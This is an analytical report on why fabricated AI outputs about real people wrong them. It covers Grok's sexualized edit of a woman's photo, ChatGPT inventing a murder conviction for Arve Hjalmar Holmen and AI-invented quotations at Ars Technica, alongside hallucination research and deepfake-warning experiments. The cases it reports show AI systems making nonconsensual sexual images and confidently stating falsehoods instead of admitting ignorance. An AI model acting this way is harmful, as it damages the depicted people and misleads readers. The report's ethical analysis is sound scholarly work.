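# What wrong is done to real people by fabricated AI outputs about them

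## Three kinds of fabrication and three explanations of the wrong

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request, called a prompt. People often ask them for information about other people or pictures of them, and some of the output is false. A fabricated output is an AI-generated image, recording or text that falsely depicts or describes an identifiable real person.

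Few people doubt that a fabricated AI output can wrong the person it is about, but it is harder to settle why. The explanation may be that the output causes damage, that it expresses contempt, or that the decision to create it belonged to that person. Which explanation is right affects how an AI model should behave when a request names a real person, and who should pay when an output wrongs someone.

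On 2 January 2026 a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X. According to the lawsuit she later filed as Jane Doe, by the next day X's chatbot, Grok, had turned it into a picture of her in a revealing bikini and posted it publicly. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, reports her claim that the picture stayed up for three days and that more than a hundred people viewed it. Doe's picture is a fairly mild example of a sexual deepfake, a realistic synthetic image or video that shows a real person nude or in a sexual way, normally without that person's consent.

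In August 2024 a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer, reported in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, was a false account of him murdering two of his sons, trying to murder a third and receiving a 21-year sentence. But it gave the number and sex of his children and his home town correctly, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025) by noyb, the digital rights group that took his complaint to Norway's data protection authority. Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact when nobody asked for a falsehood.

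The invented quotation comes from Ars Technica, which ran a story on 13 February 2026 about an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, and an AI agent that had produced a hit piece on him. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. Two days later the site retracted it and admitted in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations. According to Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, the reporter explained that he had pasted Shambaugh's text into ChatGPT while ill, got a paraphrase, and failed to check it against the original.

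All three cases involve an identifiable person, a falsehood, and an AI system that helped cause it, but the falsehoods differ. Doe's picture shows a scene that never took place, and Holmen's biography describes crimes that nobody committed. In Shambaugh's case, the only falsehood may be that a paraphrase was presented as a quotation. A paraphrase can fairly convey what a person meant and still be false as a record of their words.

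The cases also differ in whether anyone asked for the fabrication. Someone has to request a sexual deepfake, whereas Holmen asked an honest question and the reporter wanted help with a text. The deepfake is an image and the other two outputs are text. Sexual images and false murder accusations degrade the person, but an invented quotation may be neutral, or may make the speaker sound cleverer than she is. These features can combine in other ways. A user can deliberately request a false accusation, and a fabrication can be a voice. Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, retells the story of a couple who got a call in the night from what sounded like the husband's elderly parents, held at gunpoint. The couple sent the money before they discovered that scammers had cloned the voices. They plainly have a complaint, but this report is concerned with questions such as whether the parents,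 as the people imitated, have one too.

### Harm, wrong and bare wronging

Harm makes a person's life go worse, while a wrong breaches a duty owed to that person. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A café that opens across the street from yours and takes half your customers harms you without wronging you. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, give the standard philosophical example of harm without wrong, in which you injure a culpable attacker in justified self-defence.

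Philosophers like to illustrate a wrong without harm with a story by Arthur Ripstein, quoted in Healey's *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (2017). While you are at the office, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the locks. He puts on a hairnet and lint-free pajamas he brought, takes a nap in your bed and leaves everything clean. You have lost nothing, but most people still think he has wronged you.

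The nap is a candidate for what the philosopher David Owens calls a bare wronging. Here the term means a wrong to a person that sets back none of their interests except the interest in having the right respected. Owens's own definition is stricter. Taylor (2013), reviewing Owens's book *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, explains that for Owens the wrongness of a bare wronging does not come from acting against any human interest at all. For example, a friend who breaks a promise to repay a loan wrongs the lender, even if the lender never expected the money back and does not much want it. The looser definition is more useful for images and names, because some writers think a fabrication sets back a person's interest in having the say over them.

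Owens holds that people have an interest in being able to decide whether an act such as the nap counts as a wrong. Healey argues that citing this interest explains nothing until we hear how the act could make the person's life go worse. Otherwise, somebody might as well claim that a man wrongs a person on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because that person has an "interest" in his not singing. Healey sketches a less direct explanation, in which our interests in privacy and autonomy justify a general rule against using other people's beds without asking. Once that rule is in place, breaking it wrongs the owner, even when none of those interests suffers.

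An act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Bowen and Goodrich imagine a policy that uses up resources and leaves people several centuries from now with poorer lives, though still lives worth living. Because the policy also changes who is born, none of those people can complain that it made them worse off. Some objections to deepfakes similarly don't identify a wrong to the person depicted. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, considers several such objections, including that deepfake pornography corrupts its viewers, encourages violence against others, or degrades women as a group. Benn is sympathetic to many of them but notes that they don't explain what the maker did to the woman whose face was used.

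### Three accounts

On the consequential account, a fabrication is wrong because of the harm it does or risks to the person, such as distress, a lost job or a ruined name. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, add a less obvious harm: a circulating fake can force its target to speak up and deny it when they would rather have kept quiet. According to Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, most existing work on the subject concerns harm, whether to the victim's mind and reputation, to public trust in images and sounds, or to society through the injustices that deepfakes help sustain.

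On the dignitary account, a fabrication is wrong because it treats the person as an object or as having lower standing than others, regardless of the consequences. Rini and Cohen find objectification in videos that combine parts of different women into one pliable figure who cannot consent to anything. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, sees sexual deepfakes as a new form of an old practice of using images as weapons against women.

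On the rights-based account, a fabrication is wrong because it takes away a decision that belonged to the person, such as how others may use their image or name. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that the most distinctive wrong is portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. Kirkpatrick argues that it is subverting people's authority over how their image may be used. German and related law already recognises a similar right, the personality right, which protects a person's image, words and identity against unauthorised use or distortion.

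The three explanations are compatible, and writers often combine them. De Ruiter, for instance, also asks whether the deepfake deceives its viewers and what its maker intended.

### The test cases

Real cases are a poor way to distinguish the three accounts, because in a bad enough case all three condemn the same act. Doe, for example, alleges distress, humiliation and a lack of consent in the same complaint. Separating these factors requires artificial cases.

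The hidden image is a sexual deepfake that only its maker can ever see. Suppose he makes it from a colleague's holiday photographs, the software prevents copying, and she never learns it exists. This case reworks a familiar thought experiment from the philosophy of deepfake pornography. In the harmful counterpart, he sends the image to her colleagues. Hendrix reports that Doe had a similar fear, that "her employer or coworkers could see the deepfake".

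A private fake can trouble people even when it isn't sexual. Kozlovski discusses an example by the philosopher Paula Sweeney, in which a man called John builds a digital duplicate of his former partner Abigail to continue the relationship. Sweeney thinks this is intuitively a form of harassment. But in her example Abigail knows what John is doing, unlike the woman in the hidden image, and that knowledge may explain much of the intuition.

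In the disbelieved accusation, someone types an accountant's name into a chatbot and reads a false statement that a court convicted him of fraud. The reader doesn't believe it, closes the window and tells no one. In the counterpart case, the reader is an employer who believes the answer and acts on it. Holmen's experience falls somewhere between the two. He read the story about himself and could not believe it, but it frightened him anyway. He told noyb he was most scared that someone else could read it and think it true.

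In the case of the flattering quotation, a newspaper attributes a sentence invented by an AI tool to a named speaker. She agrees with every word, and her reputation improves. In the counterpart case, she loses her job because of the invented sentence. Journalism's rule on quotations has no exception for flattering ones. As Ars Technica wrote in its retraction, "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said." That is at least a duty to readers. It is less clear whether the speaker has a claim of her own when the falsehood has only benefited her.

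Each case removes the harm that people would normally cite. Nobody but the maker sees the image, nobody believes the accusation, and the quotation benefits its supposed author. If the person still has a complaint, it must rest on something other than that harm. The counterparts restore the harm and change as little else as possible, so the difference between the two verdicts gives a rough idea of how much of the wrong the harm explains. Someone could also reply that no wrong remains once the harm is gone.

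The cases do not isolate the wrong equally well. The hidden image is stipulated to carry no risk of exposure, which no real hard drive can guarantee, and readers may find it difficult to keep that in mind. The disbelieved accusation does no harm but still carries risk, because the chatbot may repeat it to someone who believes it. Even if the flattering quotation benefits the speaker, it deceives the newspaper's readers.

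Owens thinks the rare harmless cases are the central ones for analysis, because in them no harm gets mixed up with the basic wrong. Healey objects that victims in the ordinary cases have weighty interests at stake, and that those interests are plausibly what makes us care in the first place. This objection is fair, and it limits what the test cases can establish. If the hidden image wrongs the woman it shows, then harm is not necessary for a wrong, but it does not follow that harm is a side issue once the image has circulated around the office.

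### Who may have to answer for it

Up to four parties may be answerable for a fabricated output. The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it to the public, the user prompts it, and the republisher passes its output on. One party can fill several roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and Elon Musk's company xAI does the same with Grok. In the Shambaugh affair, the reporter was the user, and he and Ars Technica were the republishers. Ars Technica later fired him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In Holmen's case, the victim was the user, so no other user is to blame.

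The parties also blame one another. Women have brought a proposed class action against Musk's company xAI over sexual deepfakes from Grok, and a California federal judge has refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). xAI has in turn sued a man who used Grok to generate sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

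Liability for fabricated text often depends on what the defendant knew. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation (a false statement that damages reputation) must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the statement is an AI hallucination, it is not obvious whose state of mind this test applies to.

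## How AI systems come to produce falsehoods about a person, and whose act it is

ChatGPT falsely called Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer, though nobody at OpenAI had decided that it should and Holmen had not asked for a crime story. To work out who is to blame for such an answer, we need some idea of how it was produced.

### Guesses about little-known people

Developers train a language model in two stages, and both contribute to false statements about people. In pretraining, they fit the model to a vast body of text until the probabilities it gives to strings of words resemble those in the text. In post-training, they turn this "base model" into an assistant that answers questions.

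In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use Adam Kalai himself as an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or year right.

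The paper traces such errors to pretraining by comparing two tasks: producing statements, and merely sorting given statements into valid ones and errors. Producing is in a sense harder, because a model that makes only valid statements must in effect have sorted out all the bad candidates. Sorting is easy to learn where there is a pattern, as in spelling, but birthdays have none. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a base model errs:

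error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

For a birthday, the fraction is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones.

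A base model is more likely to get a fact wrong when its training text rarely mentions it. If 20% of birthday facts appear in that text exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample that had turned up only once. If many birthdays appear only once, many more are probably missing altogether. Most people are more like someone whose birthday appears in a single obituary than like Einstein, whose birthday models seldom get wrong.

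The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, so a chatbot can say something false about the accountant without anyone having lied about them. But the theorem concerns how often a model errs, and it doesn't explain why the guess about Holmen involved murder rather than something harmless.

Some writers go further and call hallucination inevitable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) relies on a 2024 proof that for any computable model there is some computable "ground truth" that the model gets wrong. The proof constructs this ground truth to differ somewhere from the model's output at every stage of its training. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

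The two sides define hallucination differently. In the proof, each question has a single correct output and anything else counts as a hallucination, which would seem to include "I don't know" whenever a real answer exists. So a chatbot that declines to discuss the accountant might hallucinate by the theorem's definition, but it would not accuse anyone. A developer therefore cannot use the theorem to excuse an invented fraud conviction.

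Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

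"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only above a stated level of confidence, t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each mistake. At 90%, the model loses nine points for a mistake, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The paper says the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm but considers that impractical. A model could therefore lose no more points for inventing a person's criminal conviction than for getting their birthday wrong.

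According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. When developers train a model on those preferences, the training rewards a plausible fabrication more than an admission of ignorance.

### Familiar names, shared names and paraphrases

Assistants sometimes decline to answer, and in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined by default because internal features that stood for "can't answer" were active unless something suppressed them. The name Michael Jordan activated features associated with familiar people, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. An invented name, Michael Batkin, left them active, and the model said it didn't know him. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer,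 the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

They suggest that ordinary hallucinations can arise in the same way, when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model knows little else about the person. If so, people with a slight public record, such as a local councillor or an engineer with a blog, may be the most exposed, even more than complete unknowns.

Other errors start from real information about the wrong person. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) lists "entity confusion" among the causes of false output. Suppose the accountant shares a name with a man convicted of fraud. Even if the training text reports that conviction many times, the model may attribute it to the accountant because it has no reliable way to tell that the name belongs to two people. A biography that merges them can consist entirely of statements that are true of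 one or the other.

AI systems can produce false quotations when they summarise a source. Alansari and Luqman distinguish extractive summaries, which select sentences from the source, from abstractive ones, which paraphrase it and are more prone to error. A journalist who wants quotations needs the source's exact words, but the Ars Technica reporter says he got a paraphrase.

### How often models guess

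The best current figures, given below, come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). They are based on a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which four of the firm's staff introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) and the firm revised in October 2026. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

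| Model | Developer | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

The last line does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false, since a model with broad knowledge has few opportunities to guess. But a more accurate model can still give more wrong answers if it guesses more often when it can't answer correctly. On Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of answers correct, and a net score of 67, which works out to roughly 12% of all questions answered wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers only 58% correctly but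 fewer than 5% wrongly, because it usually declines questions it can't answer correctly.

The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software, not the lives of private individuals. They measure a general tendency to guess, so the percentages don't show how likely a chatbot is to defame such a person.

### Images that someone asked for

Sexual deepfakes usually arise more simply, from a user's request. The user supplies a photograph and describes the result, and the system keeps the face and generates the rest to match. An image generator that "undresses" a colleague has done what the user wanted, whereas a chatbot that invents a conviction has failed at its task. Better calibration would not prevent the deepfake, because it doesn't result from a gap in the model's knowledge.

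Alansari and Luqman note that hallucinations are typically unintended by either the designer or the user. Deepfakes are at least a partial exception, since the user intends them even if the designer doesn't, so it is natural to call them the user's act and the model the user's tool. When a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, neither the user nor the designer intends it, which is why some people attribute the act to the chatbot itself.

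### Can a chatbot accuse anyone?

If a colleague says that the accountant is a fraudster, she has asserted it, which means that she has presented it as true and others can hold her to it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that a chatbot relates to the truth quite differently. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, summarises the case for applying the term to chatbots, which is that they produce text based on statistical probability and do not assess whether it is true.

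If asserting something means committing oneself to its truth, and a chatbot cannot commit itself to anything, then a chatbot asserts nothing. On that view, words have appeared on a screen, but no one has accused the accountant.

The claim of indifference is open to challenge. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, and that larger ones are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The system therefore has some information about whether an answer is likely to be right, even when the output doesn't reflect it. Producing a falsehood despite that information still falls well short of lying, which requires an intention to deceive. The Batkin experiment suggests something closer to an honest mistake, in which the model behaves as if it had an answer. Osler also reports David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan's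 objection that "bullshit" humanises the machine just as much as "hallucination" does.

Osler points out that people treat chatbots as conversation partners and easily trust false outputs that appear alongside accurate ones. The false answer about Holmen gave the right home town and number of children. Readers rely on such answers much as they rely on testimony, meaning what other people tell them. A railway timetable has no beliefs, but passengers plan their day around it, and the railway has to answer for its mistakes. Similarly, a company that offers a question-answering machine can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the machine has no opinions.

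The comparison is limited because someone at the railway wrote the timetable, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote or approved the story about Holmen. Reliance makes the company responsible for running an unreliable source, but that doesn't make it the author of each sentence. Reliance also helps the accountant less in the case where the accusation was disbelieved, since nobody relied on the answer. Courts have their own reasons for deciding whose statement an output is, and they can do so without settling whether machines can assert things.

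### What each party knew and could have prevented

A user who requests a fabricated image of a real person knows whom it will show, that the scene never took place, and usually that the person hasn't agreed to it. The user can also prevent the image by not asking for it.

The developer doesn't know about this particular picture, but it knows that people ask for such images, and it can train the model to refuse. The deployer's system receives the photograph and the request before the image is generated, and can block them. According to Jane Doe's lawsuit, Grok also posted her picture publicly, which it could do only because its deployer had enabled it to post on X. Someone who reposts the image may not know it is fake, but can see that it is sexual and shows a real person.

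xAI can therefore be right that its users are to blame without being blameless itself. Guilt is not a fixed quantity that the user can use up. If two people could each have stopped the picture and neither did, both have something to answer for, though he chose the victim and the company did not.

In an accidental accusation, the user typically knows least, because someone who types in the accountant's name wants information and has no reason to expect a fabricated crime. The developer doesn't know that the model will accuse this accountant, but it knows that the model will say false things about some people. A water company that expects one pipe in a thousand to burst every winter can't excuse a flooded cellar by saying it didn't know which pipe would burst. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, so the company can hardly plead ignorance of the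 general problem.

Developers can defend some errors on the grounds that a model that never risked one about a person would withhold many useful truths. This defence is reasonable, but only for errors that are hard to avoid without losing such truths. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its hallucination rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. Much of the earlier guessing was therefore unnecessary for accuracy. The trade-off may be more real at lower hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answers ten percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, and its hallucination rate is seven points higher.

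A deployer can also let the model check its answers against search results, or print a warning under each answer. A general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes is a weak precaution, because the reader still can't tell which sentence to doubt.

The person who republishes a falsehood is often the first person to choose that particular falsehood. The Ars Technica reporter had Shambaugh's text in front of him and could have checked the quotations against it in a few minutes. His illness may reduce his blame, but he was better placed than OpenAI to prevent that error. An employer who rejects the accountant because of a chatbot's answer is in a similar position, even if he never repeats the answer. In the case of the disbelieved accusation, no one plays this role, which leaves only the companies to hold responsible.

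### What missing intent changes

On the consequential account, the lack of intent changes little. An accountant who loses a job over an invented conviction suffers the same loss whether a rival requested the story or a model produced it by accident. Intent still matters indirectly, because people who mean harm choose more damaging falsehoods and send them to the people who matter most to the victim, and because knowing that somebody meant the harm can make it hurt more. But an accident that a company could have foreseen and cheaply prevented also counts as a wrong on this account.

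The dignitary account has much more difficulty, because treating someone as an object or as having lower standing seems to require somebody who takes that attitude. A user who orders a sexual deepfake of a colleague clearly does. But a language model has no view of the accountant, and the engineers who trained it have never heard of this person.

A defender of the account could argue that the company's carelessness is itself a form of contempt, since releasing a product known to invent crimes may show how little other people's names matter to the company. The carelessness is aimed at everyone alike, so it places no one below anyone else, but its effects may be unequal. If Kalai and colleagues are right, models seldom err about facts that their training text repeats often, so the famous are better protected than the obscure. That gives obscure people a complaint that someone as famous as Einstein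 would not have. It is doubtful that the company thereby treats them as inferior, since it can neglect people without looking down on them.

How much intent matters on the rights-based account is disputed. Suppose the man in Ripstein's story naps in your bed because he mistakes your house for his friend's. He may be blameless, but he has still used your bed without permission. If authority over one's name or image works the same way, an accidental fabrication can infringe it, and the lack of intent affects only how much anyone is to blame.

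The opposing view is that a decision can be taken away from a person only if somebody else makes it, and nobody decided that the accountant should be a fraudster. Also, other people may use a person's name without asking, unlike their bed. A newspaper, for example, needs no permission to report a real conviction. The accountant's right would therefore have to be narrower than a right over the use of the name, perhaps a right against false statements. But it is hard to say whether every false statement would infringe that right or only those that someone could reasonably have prevented. If only the preventable ones do, the right looks much like an ordinary duty to take care.

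## The consequential account: what happens to the person

The consequential account explains the wrong in terms of harm, so it needs an exact definition of harm. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg uses the orthodox definition in legal theory, that harming someone means invading one of their interests. People have an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out.

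Some interests are in things that almost any plan of life requires, such as health and enough money. Others are in a person's own long-range goals, such as Feinberg's examples of raising a family and producing a book. A fabrication can set back both kinds. An invented fraud conviction can drive away the accountant's clients this year and end any hope of running a firm. A sexual deepfake can make a woman afraid of her colleagues, drive her off social media or break up her relationship. Victims of either may also spend weeks denying something that never happened.

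Bad feelings alone don't always count as harm. Feinberg observes that football fans who haven't bet on a match may badly want their team to win, but few of them have a real stake in the result. By the same reasoning, a moment's irritation at a silly fake isn't a harm, but fear that stops someone sleeping for a month is, because it damages their health.

Feinberg also thinks that harm can spread between people who love each other. Loving parents have a stake in their child's welfare, so whoever harms the child harms them too. On this view, the scammers who used the elderly parents' cloned voices to get money out of their son and his wife harmed the parents through their son. But they would have harmed the parents just as much by robbing him with a stranger's voice, so this view doesn't account for any complaint the parents have about the use of their own voices.

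### A rough sum

For a false accusation, the harm comes roughly to:

harm = (people reached × share who believe it × loss per believer) + distress that needs no believer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three in ten readers believe the story about the accountant's fraud conviction, and that the accountant's distress counts as $1,000 of harm. One in ten believers would otherwise have brought in $2,000 of work, so each believer costs the accountant $200 on average. If 10 people read the accusation, the lost work comes to 10 × 0.3 × $200 = $600, and the total harm is $1,600. If 10,000 people read it, the lost work comes to $600,000 and the total harm to $601,000. Distress's share of the harm therefore falls from about 63% to about 0.2%.

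The sum is crude, since distress usually grows with the audience and some readers matter far more than others. If the ten readers are the accountant's ten biggest clients, worth $20,000 each, and three believe the claim and leave, the accountant loses $60,000. Ten thousand readers in another country might cost the accountant nothing. A chatbot's false answer may reach few people, but it can still do serious harm, because those who type in an accountant's name are often thinking of hiring that accountant.

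The loss can also go well beyond money. Rini and Cohen describe the case of Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, who was governor of Jakarta in 2016 when somebody cut a single word from a video of his speech so that he seemed to criticise the Koran. Not everyone believed the video, but enough people did that he lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy.

### Harms that need no believer

Rini and Cohen argue that a deepfake can harm its target even if it fools nobody. They illustrate this with a legend about Lyndon Johnson, which they think is almost certainly untrue. Johnson supposedly told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. When the aide protested that no one would believe it, Johnson replied that he just wanted to make the man deny it. Their updated version uses a deepfake video. Most viewers guess that it is fake, but they laugh anyway, journalists ask thinly coded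 questions, and the candidate finally has to call a press conference.

They call this illocutionary harm, from the philosophical term for what a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or denying. They draw on Rachel McKinney's work on "extracted speech", such as confessions that police pressure innocent people into making. Extracting speech can wrong the speaker through its consequences, as when a court convicts on the confession. It can also be wrong in itself, because it overrides the speaker's ability to decide what to say.

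Even a fake with true content can force a person to respond. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, and for several years de Rossi avoided the subject with reporters. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had instead released a deepfake in which she announced that she was a lesbian. She would have had to either deny the truth or confirm it before she was ready.

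Rini and Cohen also list what they call virtual domination. Users of a Reddit forum casually requested videos of particular women in particular sex acts. Most of the women were celebrities, but some were former girlfriends or acquaintances. Rini and Cohen take the users' need to see a specific woman obey as a sign that the videos are as much about power as about sex.

Rini and Cohen's last item, which they call the most speculative, is "panoptic gaslighting". Gaslighting means manipulating people into distrusting their own perceptions and memories. Here the manipulator keeps posting slightly altered videos of last night's party or last week's dinner, until the victim no longer trusts their memory at all. Rini and Cohen cite experiments in which simpler fakes changed what people believed about their own past. Participants who saw doctored photographs of themselves with the wrong consumer brands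 often accepted those brands as their favourites. Others saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game and signed false confessions, and many of them made up reasons why they might have cheated. Those experiments changed beliefs about single events, a much smaller effect than destroying someone's trust in their memory as a whole.

Of the three, the attack on memory fits Feinberg's definition best, because someone who can't trust their own memory is worse off in almost everything they do, whatever the manipulator thinks of them. Virtual domination fits badly, because Rini and Cohen's claim that such videos turn real people into "digital toys" is about dignity. It describes how the makers treat a woman, and it holds even if she loses nothing.

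The forced denial is harder to fit into this account. The candidate loses time and suffers embarrassment, which the sum can include under distress. But Rini and Cohen insist that the harm goes beyond anguish and reputation, because the victims "are abused specifically in their capacity as a speaker". They would presumably still call it a harm if the press conference took five minutes and won the candidate votes. The candidate's life would then be no worse in any ordinary sense, and the complaint would again be about how someone treated the candidate.

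### What warnings and labels achieve

If much of the harm depends on belief, an obvious remedy is to tell viewers when something is fake. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on how well such warnings work.

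The first two experiments used a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed to admit in a bar to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. A control group in the bribery experiments saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. The table gives the share of each group who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

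| Experiment | Participants | Fake, no warning | Fake, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 175, US | not tested | 53% | 12% |
| 2: bribe | 275, US | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| 3: eating meat | 223, UK | 88% | 56% | not tested |

In the second experiment, the warning removed about half of the video's effect. Believing the warning didn't help much. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to find Carter guilty. The video also made participants consider him less suitable for public office.

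A label that halves the share of viewers who are swayed by a fake is useful, but if the audience doubles, as many people are swayed as before. A platform that labels a fake but leaves it online, where it can keep spreading, may therefore do the victim more harm than one that removes it. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that regulators consider removal or prohibition.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a weakness in their experiments. Carter doesn't exist, so participants were judging a fictional man on the basis of a fictional fake, and some may have just answered a question about the story. The researchers defend using invented people by pointing out that people readily judge film characters guilty even though they know the film is fiction, but this could equally explain why participants disregarded the warning.

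*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered their ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction together cut the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with its effect on people who got no warning and heard the witness described as a respected doctor.

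Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in the story, because somebody drove the car and viewers have no other suspect. If so, a correction might work better when it identifies the driver. They also note a drawback to attacking the witness. A real person in her position would have accused nobody, but would now have to live down both the fabricated accusation and the fabricated attack on her.

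*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, provides evidence about real people. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, the researchers showed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands either genuine political speeches or deepfakes. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an anti-immigrant monologue. Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought less of both politicians, especially viewers who had previously supported them. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The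 damage largely faded within a week.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reported a more encouraging result. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal seriously damaged an innocent politician, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. The two findings may be compatible. Viewers already doubted the Pelosi and Buma videos, so a fact-check had less false belief to correct, whereas belief in the scandal may have caused most of the damage in Dan's experiment.

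It is less clear how far this applies to chatbot accusations, which are usually text. Dan found no substantial damage from text-only fakes. But Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports an Irish study in which deepfakes did not consistently reduce support for politicians more than the same falsehoods in writing. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) also found that people believed deepfakes about as readily as false text or audio.

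A warning label on one person's deepfake may also shift harm to someone whose deepfake the platform missed. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, according to research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

The sum therefore needs correcting, since it assumes that people who don't believe an accusation do no damage. Suppose the 7,000 unconvinced readers in the large case cost the accountant an average of $20 each, because a few of them hire someone else to be safe. That adds $140,000 to the harm.

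### The three cases

The hidden image deceives no viewers and causes no distress, so it harms the woman only if it changes how its maker treats her. He is her colleague, and the experiments give some reason to suspect that a picture can affect him even though he knows it is false. If he starts leaving her out of meetings, he has harmed her. But if he treats her exactly as before, nothing has happened to her, so on the consequential account he has not wronged her.

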